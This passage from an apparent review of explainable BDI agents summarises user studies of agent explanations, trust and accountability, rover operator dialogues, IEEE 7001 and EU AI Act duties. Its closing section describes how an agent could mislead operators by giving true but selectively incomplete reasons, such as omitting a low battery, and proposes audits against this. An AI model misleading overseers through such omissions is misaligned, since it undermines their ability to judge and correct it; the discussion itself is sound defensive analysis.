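| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | It explains why the agent fetched this card. |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Cut | It also explains only the choice of the kitchen. |

The answer also includes the fact that the kitchen machine needs a card, which isn't among the six. A developer can see this in the goal-plan tree, but a visitor may not know it, and the answer makes little sense without it. Winikoff and colleagues' 2021 algorithm would supply it as a preparatory factor. Under the 2026 rules, the program should take it from the tree and add it to the chosen factors. Otherwise, a language model might fill it in based on how office coffee machines usually work, and that could be wrong in another office.

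Small changes in phrasing can also make an explanation inaccurate. "I had my own, so I couldn't borrow one" sounds natural, but "couldn't" is wrong because a colleague's card was available and the agent preferred not to use it.

These cuts suit this particular visitor and question. Someone who works in the building already knows about the machine, and a listener's age may matter as well as their expertise. The program should store the factors it left out. If the visitor then asks "why the kitchen?", it can answer that it didn't think Ann was in her office and that it preferred the kitchen to the shop.

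## Testing whether the explanations help people

A faithful, well-worded explanation can still fail to help its reader understand the agent, so builders have to test explanations on people. Researchers have tested the explanations of BDI agents since around 2010, mostly by asking people which ones they like. Few have checked whether explanations help people judge an agent or work with it. In 2026, Winikoff compared explained actions with unexplained ones and found no clear benefit from the explanations.

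### What a tester can measure

An explanation can help in several ways, and each needs its own measure:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Show several explanations and ask which the person likes best. | People may like one that helps them less. |
| Perceived quality | Show one explanation and ask for a rating. | People have nothing to compare it with. |
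| Understanding | Ask what the agent would do in a new situation. | "Do you understand?" measures only a feeling. |
| Trust | Ask how far the person trusts the agent. | More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. |
| Reliance | Count how often the person follows the agent's advice or lets it act. | People may rely on an agent out of habit or lack of time. |
| Task result | Measure the errors, time or score of the person and agent together. | A capable agent can get good results even if its explanations are useless. |

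These outcomes can diverge. The owner of the beer robot may prefer the friendlier "I wanted you to have a beer" to "I did not believe there was beer in the fridge", but only the second answer would lead them to check whether the robot had missed a beer behind the milk. They may also distrust the robot and still let it place orders because the shop is far away.

Winikoff cites a study by Amitai and others in which the explanations people preferred were not the most effective. In a driving study by Omeiza and others, contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but people who received them were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

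### Goals or beliefs

The early studies mostly measured which single reason people would choose. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues compare three of these studies, all about virtual characters in training exercises.

In one study, eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors played through a scenario about a fire aboard a ship. They then explained 12 of the characters' actions in whatever way they thought would help trainees. Their 88 explanations each contained one or two factors, and 46% of these factors were beliefs. The instructors then chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for the same actions, each with a single factor, and picked a belief only about a quarter of the time. They therefore seemed to value beliefs less when they had to choose one explanation from a list, which is a reason not to rely on multiple-choice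 questions alone.

Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, put similar questions to 20 people who did not know the job in the exercise, which was leading a team of firefighters. They chose among four explanations for each of 16 actions. Their choices depended heavily on how the action fitted into the goal tree:

| Kind of action | Goal above it | Goal two levels up | Enabling belief | Next step |
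|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several done in any order | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| One of several in a fixed order | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| One option out of several | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| Done only under certain conditions | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

People overwhelmingly wanted the explanation to cite a belief when the agent had chosen one option over others or had acted because of a particular circumstance. This makes sense because the agent's goal is the same whichever option it takes, so the goal can't explain the choice.

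In the pancake study described earlier, Broekens and colleagues had 30 people rate explanations from 1 to 5 instead of choosing among them. Naming the next step scored 3.4 for usefulness when the actions could happen in any order, but only 1.8 when the order was fixed. For actions that were one of several options, the best pattern was to give the goal above the action in the agent's goal tree, which scored 3.0. Even the best patterns were mediocre, since the middle of the scale is 3. Harbers and colleagues call the best scores above average because they compare them with 2.5. When the same people could choose freely from the goal tree, they selected 1.7 factors on average, often a belief together with a goal.

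The navy instructors and the cooks, who knew their tasks, tended to favour explanations that gave the agent's goals, while the people new to firefighting tended to favour ones that gave its beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers can guess what an agent is trying to achieve but not the circumstances that led to an action. Experts may also pay more attention to the bigger picture. Both ideas are plausible, but the three studies also differed in their tasks and questions, so they can't show that expertise made the difference.

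*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes a 2017 study that gave two groups the same task. At a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, a small humanoid robot presented nine things it might do to help a child called Jimmy. For each action, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 of the parents chose between a goal and a belief as the explanation. For example, the robot had told Jimmy to take sugar when his blood sugar was low, either because it wanted to teach him to cope (a goal) or because he did not yet know what to do (a belief).

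Adults and children both preferred explanations that gave the goal. The median adult chose the goal for seven of the nine actions, and the median child for six (p = 0.042). This small difference is a weak reason to build separate explanations for children and adults. The participants also answered in small groups, and everyone in a small group heard the actions in the same order. Kaptein notes that both the adults and the children knew a lot about diabetes, so their preference for goals fits the pattern among the experts.

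### Surveys that favoured stated preferences

None of these studies offered people explanations that cited a valuing. Winikoff and colleagues tested such explanations in a survey of 109 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person read about Jo's search for coffee, learned which source he had used and ranked five explanations. Each of three groups saw Jo use a different source.

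Two of the five explanations did better than the rest: one that combined a valuing with beliefs, and one that gave a specific valuing, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". In two of the three groups, people ranked the combination above the specific valuing. The vague claim that this was the best possible coffee came last, except among people who had seen Jo go to the shop, where the coffee really was the best. Harbers's pattern of a goal with its enabling beliefs also did worse than the top two.

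Winikoff and Sidorenko used a phone assistant called SAM that had bought its user a bus ticket without asking. The user normally walked or cycled home. The longest explanation had four kinds of factor:

- No bicycle was available, but money was (beliefs).
- The bus was the fastest way home, which SAM thought mattered most to the user (a valuing).
- SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus (a link, the kind of factor called preparatory earlier).
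- SAM wanted the user to be able to catch the bus (a desire).

The other four explanations left out some of these. People rated each for whether it was believable, acceptable and comprehensible, then ranked all five. Winikoff and Sidorenko used a statistical model of the rankings to estimate how each kind of factor changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

| Factor in the explanation | Odds of preference, compared with leaving it out |
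|---|---|
| Valuing | 11 times as high |
| Belief | 2.3 times as high |
| Desire | 1.7 times as high |
| Link | 0.3 times as high |

The most popular explanation contained only the valuing and beliefs. The result for links is hard to interpret because only the longest explanation had one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko also note this and don't recommend dropping links yet.

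The large effect of valuings may partly reflect this scenario. SAM's preference concerned something the user cared about, and it explained why SAM hadn't left them to walk, which was the obvious question. People might not respond the same way to a robot that preferred one corridor to another for its own reasons. However, the coffee survey also supports including valuings, and it used a different agent, so builders have good reason to include them wherever the agent really had a choice.

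Neither survey shows that valuings make people better at judging an agent. The bus survey's only question about trust was whether people agreed that they trusted SAM because it could explain what it did. Someone could disagree because they distrusted SAM or because they trusted it for another reason. Testers should ask about trust and its cause in separate questions.

### Children who ignored explained suggestions

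A preference survey takes a few minutes, but people may use an agent for months. Kaptein describes a 2019 study in which 48 Dutch and Italian children aged 6 to 14 used a diabetes support program for two and a half to three months. A virtual robot asked quiz questions, gave tips and suggested tasks. Each child alternately received explanations that stated a goal, explanations that put the goal in emotional terms, and no explanations. A goal explanation might begin "I want you to learn", and the emotional version "It would make me happy if you learned".

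Kaptein measured what the children did. The style of explanation made no significant difference to how many quiz questions they answered or how often they asked for another tip. The children could also press a question mark to ask for an explanation, but only three ever did so in both styles. It did make a difference to whether they followed the robot's suggestion to do the task at the top of a list of four:

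| Explanation | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Goal | 7% |
| Goal in emotional terms | 11% |

The overall difference was significant (p = 0.037), but neither style differed significantly from no explanation after correcting for the number of comparisons. Combining the two styles gave a clearer result (p = 0.011), though Kaptein added this test after the main analysis. Judging by their degrees of freedom, the tests on suggestions seem to cover only 15 of the children. This is too little evidence to conclude that explanations discourage children, but it doesn't show that they help either.

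Kaptein suggests that the children may not have read the longer messages and so picked tasks more or less at random. That doesn't fit the figures very well, because a random choice from four tasks would match the suggestion 25% of the time, which is close to the result without explanations and far above the result with them. But closing the list also counted as rejecting the suggestion, and the children may have closed it more often when there was more to read.

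Kaptein also suggests that the children may have decided they already knew what the task would teach. If so, the explanation worked, even though the children relied less on the agent. To judge whether a child had a good reason for ignoring the advice, a tester needs to know whether the advice suited that child.

Another weakness was that most tasks served several learning goals, and the program picked one at random to mention in its explanation. The study therefore provides little evidence about explanations that give the reasons behind the agent's choice.

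### Winikoff's comparison of full, contrastive and no explanations

Winikoff wanted to know whether contrastive explanations are better than full ones, and whether either is better than no explanation. The study recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned each person to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

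Everyone read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each scenario described the situation and what the robot or drone did, followed by an explanation if the person's group received one. In one scenario, the robot had no mixer and mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it did not have a mixer.

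After each scenario, people said how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail, and how well they felt they understood. After the third scenario for each system, people answered a longer set of questions about trust. Near the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations for every scenario and said which they preferred.

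Winikoff received 161 responses, then excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. That left 104 people, and the reported averages imply groups of 34 (contrastive), 35 (full) and 35 (none).

Preferences varied by scenario, and so did confidence that the system had acted correctly:

| What the system did | Which explanation people preferred | Significant differences in confidence |
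|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot mixed by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone flew towards a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone handed over supplies | Neither | None |
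| Drone flew to the depot | Split, with many people on each side | None |

The explanation people prefer does not always improve other outcomes. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, but those who received the full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than those who received no explanation.

The groups that had seen only one kind of explanation did not differ significantly in how they rated its quality or level of detail in any scenario. The clear preferences appeared only when people saw both versions together. A side-by-side comparison is more sensitive because each person judges both explanations by the same standard, but someone using a real robot would normally see only one.

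Trust differed between the groups. These are the median scores on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, both for the robot (p = 0.009) and for the drone (p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. Trust in the group without explanations fell between the other two, so full explanations may have lowered trust at least as much as contrastive ones raised it. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations can reduce trust and confidence.

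### How much weight these results can bear

The preferences in the first four scenarios are solid, with p-values of 0.004 or less, but some of the other results are weaker. Winikoff tested each scenario separately, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. The higher confidence with contrastive explanations meets that threshold in the cupboard scenario (p = 0.005) but not in the scenario about mixing by hand (p = 0.040). Contrastive explanations also made people feel they understood better, but only in the mixing scenario, and that result misses the threshold too (p = 0.041).

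The finding that a full explanation was worse than none needs the same caution. The p-values were 0.010 and 0.012 after a correction for comparing three groups, but apparently not for testing six scenarios. Correcting for both would make them narrowly miss significance. Kaptein's result with children points in a similar direction, so the risk is worth taking seriously, but these results don't show that explanations generally do harm.

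The study was also too small to show that explanations make no difference. With about 35 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Explanations could have a smaller but still useful effect on trust that this study would probably miss.

Dropping the 27 people with inconsistent answers is a bigger concern than dropping those who failed the attention checks. Winikoff removed anyone whose short and long trust scores for either system differed by at least 2 points out of 10. But the scores might also differ for someone whose trust changed as they read the scenarios, and the explanations could have caused that change. The final groups were almost equal in size, so the rule probably didn't remove many more people from one group than another. Results that include those people would still be useful.

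The reported medians also contain a mistake. One passage gives the scores for full explanations as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, which matches the table, but another passage swaps them. Full explanations come last for both systems either way, so the mistake changes the size of the gaps but not the order.

Part of the apparent advantage of contrastive explanations may come from an error in the full ones. In the last two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation said that it had a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanation left this out. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had good reason to trust the drone less, and the long trust questions came right after these scenarios.

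None of the six full explanations contained a valuing, the kind of factor people liked most in the earlier surveys. The results might differ for an agent that had chosen between several options and could say which it preferred.

The most serious limitation is that Winikoff treated both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust counted as a success. An explanation that made people trust any robot more, including a faulty one, would have done equally well. Lower confidence may also have been justified. In the charging scenario, the drone had agreed to guide a responder and then flew off to charge, and perhaps the full explanation made people question that decision. A study needs to include some clearly wrong actions to test whether explanations improve people's judgement.

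### Working with a BDI teammate

Margarita Radeva and Rafael Cardoso measured cooperation instead of reactions to written scenarios. Their paper, *Towards Collaborative BDI Agents for Human-AI Teamwork*, was on the 2026 EMAS programme. They built BDI agents for a research version of *Overcooked*, a game in which players must coordinate to prepare and deliver meals in a shared kitchen. In a controlled user study, they compared a BDI agent with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

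The BDI agent collaborated better, and people found its behaviour more predictable and its intentions easier to interpret. This is encouraging because the participants had to work with the agent. But Radeva and Cardoso compared different agents rather than the same agent with and without explanations. A teammate that reliably fetches the next onion is easy to predict even if it never explains itself. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the behaviour, a tester would need to give some players the BDI agent with its explanations turned off.

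### A test that includes the agent's mistakes

A better test would show people a mixture of correct and incorrect actions and have them decide, each time, whether to let the action stand. For the beer robot, the cases could look like this:

| Case | What happens | What the explanation should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | The fridge is empty, and the robot orders beer. | The robot did not believe there was beer, and it was right. |
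| False belief | Two bottles are behind the milk, but the robot orders more. | The robot did not believe there was beer. |
| Faulty plan | A delivery is already on its way, but the robot orders again. | The robot checked only the fridge. |
| Wrong preference | Beer is in the fridge, but the programmer ranked ordering above fetching. | The robot could have fetched a beer but preferred to order. |

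People need a way to check what the robot tells them, such as a photograph of the fridge or a delivery receipt. Without this, they can't tell whether its beliefs are true, however good the explanation is. Most of the actions should be correct, because people who see a mistake every other time will start to doubt everything. Six of 24 cases could contain mistakes, two of each kind, with the order of cases varied from person to person.

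The main result should be how well people distinguish correct actions from wrong ones:

```
judgement = share of correct actions they let stand
          - share of wrong actions they let stand
```

The following invented results show why both shares matter:

| Group | Correct actions they let stand | Wrong actions they let stand | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
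| Explanation A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Explanation B | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

Explanation A makes people accept more of the agent's actions, both correct and mistaken, so it would probably score well on a trust questionnaire without improving anyone's judgement. Explanation B hardly changes how people treat correct actions but helps them catch half of the mistakes they would otherwise miss.

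The test needs at least four groups. One gets no explanation, one gets a full explanation, one gets a contrastive explanation, and one gets a filler text that is as long as the full explanation but gives no reasons. The filler group shows whether any effect comes from having more to read, as may have happened with the children and with Winikoff's full explanations. Before seeing any explanation, people in every group should say what they expected the agent to do, so that the contrastive explanation can address the foil each person had in mind. If that foil isn't in the agent's goal tree, the agent should say so, and the tester should count how often this happens.

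After the decisions, the tester can ask everyone to predict what the robot will do in a few new situations, this time without explanations, which tests understanding directly. Questions about trust and preference can come last, so that they don't influence the decisions. A question about trust in technology in general should come at the very start, because the answers partly predict later ones. General trust correlated with trust in the particular system at 0.46 for SAM, 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. Taking general trust into account makes differences between the explanations easier to see.

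The number of people a test needs depends on how large an improvement would matter. If each person judged one wrong action, a tester would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who caught it. Fewer people are enough if each judges several wrong actions, provided the analysis accounts for the tendency of one person's answers to be alike. The tester should choose the main comparison and the rules for excluding people before seeing any data, and shouldn't exclude anyone because of their answers about trust.

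The test is also worth repeating after a few weeks of use, because by then people may have stopped reading the explanations, or learned enough about the agent to need explanations only for unusual actions.

Tests of a dialogue should also measure whether it helps people find their own mistakes. The tester can give people a false assumption, such as that the Mars rover still believed the terrain was safe, and ask them afterwards what they had got wrong. The comparison group should get a one-off explanation and the same amount of time. The tester should record how many people in each group find the mistake, how many questions they ask, and how many give up.

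## Using explanations to set trust and support oversight

Someone who oversees an agent usually asks "why?" to decide whether to let it carry on, stop it, or correct one of its beliefs or plans, or, if something has already gone wrong, to work out who was responsible. If the beer robot answers that it did not believe there was beer in the fridge, the owner can check the fridge before letting the order through. If it answers that it prefers ordering to fetching, checking the fridge won't help, and the owner needs to get the preference changed.

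### Appropriate trust

Trust in a system is appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Overtrust means relying on a system for something it does badly, and undertrust means not relying on it for something it does well. One person can do both with the same robot, for example by trusting its unreliable camera while double-checking routes that it plans well.

An explanation of a faulty robot's behavior should therefore lower trust, ideally only in the faulty part. An operator who learns that a rover keeps stopping because of one unreliable sensor can check that sensor's reports and rely on the rover for everything else.

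### People who followed a robot they had seen fail

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a mock fire to see whether people would follow a guide robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led each volunteer to a conference room, but with some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

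All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly minutes before. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Most of the volunteers were college students, and some may also have followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it. Still, all of them followed it, which suggests that seeing a robot make mistakes doesn't reliably make people careful when it matters.

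Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested whether it makes a difference if the robot gives a reason. They used an online simulation, with about 60 people for each message. The robot first led people in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. When the alarm went off, a crowd ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another:

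| The robot's message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last message almost quadrupled the share of people who followed the robot, even though the robot's exit and the crowd's were equally far away. The increase with the two least informative messages was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that giving a reason is enough, whatever the reason. In addition, the figure for no message came from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

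In a second experiment, a longer explanation of how the robot knew the way persuaded no more people than the short one and slowed escape by about seven seconds.

An investigator could look up whether a BDI agent really believed that its exit was the closest, and where that belief came from. Someone in a smoke-filled corridor can't do this, so the robot's reasons have to be checked before an emergency, and the robot should give only reasons that passed the check.

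### Who broke the rule

Unlike trust, which concerns what to do next, accountability mostly concerns what has already happened. *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (2022) separates giving an explanation from being held responsible. People often need an explanation of what went wrong to decide whom to hold responsible, but the explanation isn't enough by itself. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), drawing on Mulgan, adds that accountability requires explanations of actions and, unlike responsibility, cannot be shared. A BDI agent can explain its actions, but it can't pay damages or lose a licence, so its explanation has to help people find the person or organisation that can.

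In 2021, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, in *Towards Accountability*, tested whether explanations help people assign accountability for what happens on the road. The full results are in a thesis by Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. In the study, 101 people looked at 24 illustrated scenarios involving a self-driving car. Each of four groups saw a different kind of caption:

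- why the car did what it did
- why it didn't do something else
- what would happen if it acted differently
- what it was doing, with no reason

Everyone then took a 30-question quiz about new scenarios without captions. Ten of the questions were about which road users had or had not broken a rule.

The "why not" group scored highest, averaging 20.2, followed by the "why" group at 17.8 and the other two groups at about 16. The "why not" group did not score significantly higher than the "why" group overall, but it did on the accountability questions (p = 0.007) and on predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04).

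The captions' wording may explain some of this. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" captions ended with the road rule, for instance that vehicles on a side road must yield to those on the main road. The "why" captions mentioned the offence instead. People who have just read the rule should find it easier to spot who broke it, even if the caption draws no contrast.

The study also can't show whether captions could persuade people that a car was in the right when it was at fault, which is the case that should worry an overseer most. In the collisions that people saw with captions, another road user was at fault, and the template for the "why not" captions called for an explanation of why the car was in the right.

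Understanding the car better didn't make people trust it more. Their trust mostly fell, and it didn't correlate with their quiz scores. In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues conclude that other measures may be necessary to increase trust. But people who have just seen several crashes may be right to trust the car less, and one participant gave the crashes as a reason.

### A rover that changes course

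*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a situation where an operator would have to act on an explanation. The paper was published in October 2022, and a preprint went online in June 2026. It proposes a design that nobody had yet built. Its example is a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings at waypoints. The rover must keep a set distance from the drums of waste and avoid areas of high radiation if it can.

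A BDI agent makes the rover's main decisions, and a separate program, the Explainer, answers questions about them. Both receive all sensor information. Other components may exchange information directly only if the agent and the Explainer receive it at the same time. Machine learning is limited to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

In the example, the rover is travelling from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when its sensors report an obstacle, so it goes to Waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the rover answers that there is an obstacle between A and B and that it is not supposed to hit obstacles.

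Suppose the operator is sure that the way was clear. They could continue with Dennis and Oren's protocol, using these two invented plans, with priorities in brackets:

```
drive_to_B (2)    on_patrol, path_clear -> do(drive_B)
divert_to_C (1)   on_patrol             -> do(drive_C)
```

The protocol has no "instead of" question, so the operator asks why the rover did not drive to B at time 32. The dialogue follows the same pattern as the earlier one about the rover that stopped at the waypoint. The operator claims that the rover selected `drive_to_B` at time 31 because it was on patrol and believed the path was clear. The rover agrees that it was on patrol, but says it had not believed the path was clear since time 30, when a percept removed that belief.

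The dialogue ends there, with the operator and the rover disagreeing about a percept. It can't show who is right, because the rover would give the same answers for a real obstacle and for dirt on the lens. The architecture paper suggests showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle. The operator needs that or a similar independent check to decide.

### The remedy depends on the disagreement

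If the operator had expected something else of the rover, the dialogue would have ended differently and called for a different remedy:

| How the dialogue ends | What the check finds | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a percept | The image shows an empty path. | Sensor fault | Correct the belief and repair the sensor. |
| With a percept | The image shows a fallen barrier. | Mistaken operator | Correct the operator's view and leave the rover alone. |
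| The rover doesn't know the operator's plan. | The site needs a plan for driving round obstacles. | Missing plan | Write the plan and test it. |
| The two rank a pair of plans differently. | Site policy agrees with the operator. | Wrong priority | Change the ranking and test it. |

If a sensor is faulty, the operator should keep the rover where it is until a second sensor or a person confirms that the path is clear. An operator who could delete the rover's belief in an obstacle might cause a collision if the obstacle is real. After the repair, the maintenance team can also search the trace for every other decision that relied on the same sensor.

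A plan may be missing for a good reason. Driving round the obstacle could bring the rover too close to a drum, in which case the operator needs correcting, not the rover. If people at the site do want the plan, developers should repeat their safety checks after adding it. For agents written in Gwendolen, they can use a model checker, a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of the agent's code.

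The priority case would arise if the rover also had a plan to stop and wait for instructions, and the operator expected it to use that plan. Both plans would apply, and the rover would divert because its plan to divert ranked higher. The people who set the site's safety policy should decide which plan ranks higher, not an operator in the middle of a patrol. As with the inspection robot that checked barrels before walls, the rover may be the only participant that can detect the mismatch, so the interface has to show the operator the ranking.

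An operator who makes a mistake may have been working from an old map. If several operators make the same mistake, the site should fix the map or the display rather than retrain each of them.

The remedies also suggest where to start looking for whoever is responsible, but the search may need to go beyond the rover's trace. For example, the maintenance team may have asked for a new sensor months ago and been refused, and the trace would not include that request.

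### What IEEE 7001 asks for

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise its requirements, which differ for five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale. The scale for end users runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5, and a dialogue that draws only on the trace would meet some of its levels:

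| Level | What end users get | Would the dialogue provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General information about how the system works | No, this needs a separate document. |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | No, though the plan library could supply part of it. |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about particular cases | Yes |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | No, the agent would have to run its reasoning on an imagined situation. |
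| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Partly, since it adapts to what people say but waits for them to ask. |

In one of the standard's examples, a medical diagnosis system, clinicians need interactive general information as well as answers to "why?" and "what if?". A builder who offered only the dialogue would not meet all of these needs.

The standard requires an event data recorder, similar to an aircraft's black box, for accident investigators. A BDI trace could serve much of the same purpose if it survives the accident and nobody can alter it. A dialogue about past actions can't provide what some other groups need. Certifiers need to know how developers verified and tested the system, and bystanders need a warning if its sensors are collecting data about them.

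### What the EU AI Act asks for, and when

The EU's AI Act is law rather than a voluntary standard, and its timetable changed in July 2026, when the Official Journal of the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The provisions that matter most for explanation now apply from these dates:

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
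| Article 86 | Explaining the AI system's role in a decision, and the main elements of the decision, to a person it seriously affects | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | For high-risk systems: automatic logs, clear information for the organisations that use them, and effective human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The amended *Article 113* sets the general starting date and postpones only certain sections on high-risk systems. The law firm COBALT confirms that the duties in Article 50 were not postponed. For high-risk systems, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

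Article 86 formally applies already, but it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Either of the later dates might apply to the waste-store rover. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III, and machinery among the products that EU safety law already covers. The July regulation also amended the EU's machinery rules, so a builder would have to check which rules apply. These EU rules would not bind a rover used only in the United Kingdom, whose nuclear regulator helped to write the principles behind the architecture.

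A trace-based dialogue would help most with Articles 12 and 14. The trace is an automatic log, and the dialogue helps an overseer interpret what the agent did. But under Article 14, overseers should also be able to override or stop the system, and should be aware that people tend to rely on it too much. So the rover would need a stop control that works whether or not anyone has asked it a question, and its operators would need training that includes cases where the rover is wrong.

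For Article 86, an organisation making a decision about someone's benefits, for example, could use the trace to explain the agent's part in it. The organisation would still have to explain what its own staff did with the agent's output. The dialogue helps with Article 50 only if it opens by telling people that they are talking to a program, and it does not help provide the general information required by Article 13.

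### A scoresheet for explainability

Laws and standards leave a buyer with little detail to compare. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez designed their scoresheet to fill this gap. It doesn't produce a number. Whoever fills it in first identifies the people who need explanations and what they need them for, then ticks boxes and answers short questions. For a rover that uses Dennis and Oren's protocol, the entries might be:

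| Part of the scoresheet | Entry for the rover |
|---|---|
| Access to source code, training data, developers and trusted domain experts | Depends on the supplier |
| Veracity: do explanations match the real reasons? | High, if the trace is accurate |
| General information: how the system works, and how well | None from the dialogue |
| Features of the answers | Interactive, and different people can get different answers. No indication of confidence or of how far a reason applies to other cases. |
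| Concepts | Beliefs, percepts, goals and actions, with plans and priorities under "other" |
| Types of question | "Did?", "why?" and "why not?" about the past. Nothing about the future or imagined situations. |
| Automation | Full for formal questions. Ordinary language needs extra software. |

An assessor can test veracity by experiment as well as by asking the developers. One method is to look for two situations in which the system acts differently, even though everything in its explanation for the first is also true of the second. For example, suppose the rover is on patrol in two runs, but diverts in one and drives on in the other. If it explains the diversion only by saying that it was on patrol, it has left out the reason that made the difference.

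Winikoff and colleagues filled in the scoresheet for six systems. ChatGPT, recommending activities to a traveller, answered many types of question, but they found no information on whether anything ensured that its explanations matched its real reasons. A service robot that plans its own tasks kept a reliable log, but developers had to turn the log into explanations by hand. A BDI search-and-rescue simulation did well both at answering questions and at giving explanations that matched its real reasons.

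That last result is weak evidence for BDI agents, because the simulation used TriQPAN, which two of the scoresheet's three creators had helped to develop. Nobody else had used the scoresheet when they published it. For now, the scoresheet is more useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a bank could, for example, use it to specify what explanations a new loan system must provide, and that regulators might do the same for a whole sector.

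### When a true answer is not enough

A faithful explanation can reveal a bad reason. For example, the rover might truthfully say that it entered an area of high radiation because finishing the patrol ranked higher than avoiding radiation. This is useful to an operator who thinks the ranking is wrong. But Dennis and Oren's dialogue finds only disagreements, so it won't expose a bad ranking if the operator has learned the same one from the rover's manual. Someone also has to compare the rover's reasons with the site's safety rules.

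An explanation also comes too late to prevent the harm it explains, but it can prevent later harm, particularly if operators ask about near misses and small surprises as well as accidents. The hazardous-environment architecture also lets the Explainer test an instruction without carrying it out. In the paper's example, a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X, and the Explainer answers that the waypoint is too close to a drum on the map. An inspector could test a whole list of forbidden instructions this way in a simulator before anyone connects the software to a robot.

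A refusal in such a test depends on what the agent believes at the time. If the drum were missing from its map, the rover would have no reason to refuse. A model checker can cover far more situations than an inspector's list, but neither can verify that the map is right.

An agent that records what its listener believes could use that record to mislead. Dennis and Oren's rules forbid false claims but let participants leave out anything nobody asks about. Suppose the rover diverted because of both an obstacle and a low battery, and the operator has already said they worry about the battery. An answer that mentions only the obstacle is true, and the operator will probably argue with it less. This could happen without anyone planning it if a builder tuned the choice of reasons to make operators more satisfied.

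The builder can reduce this risk by letting the program leave out only facts the listener has already stated, and by storing the full list of reasons for an auditor. The auditor can then ask the same question while posing as different listeners. The answers may be worded differently, but none should leave out a reason that would have changed what the listener did.

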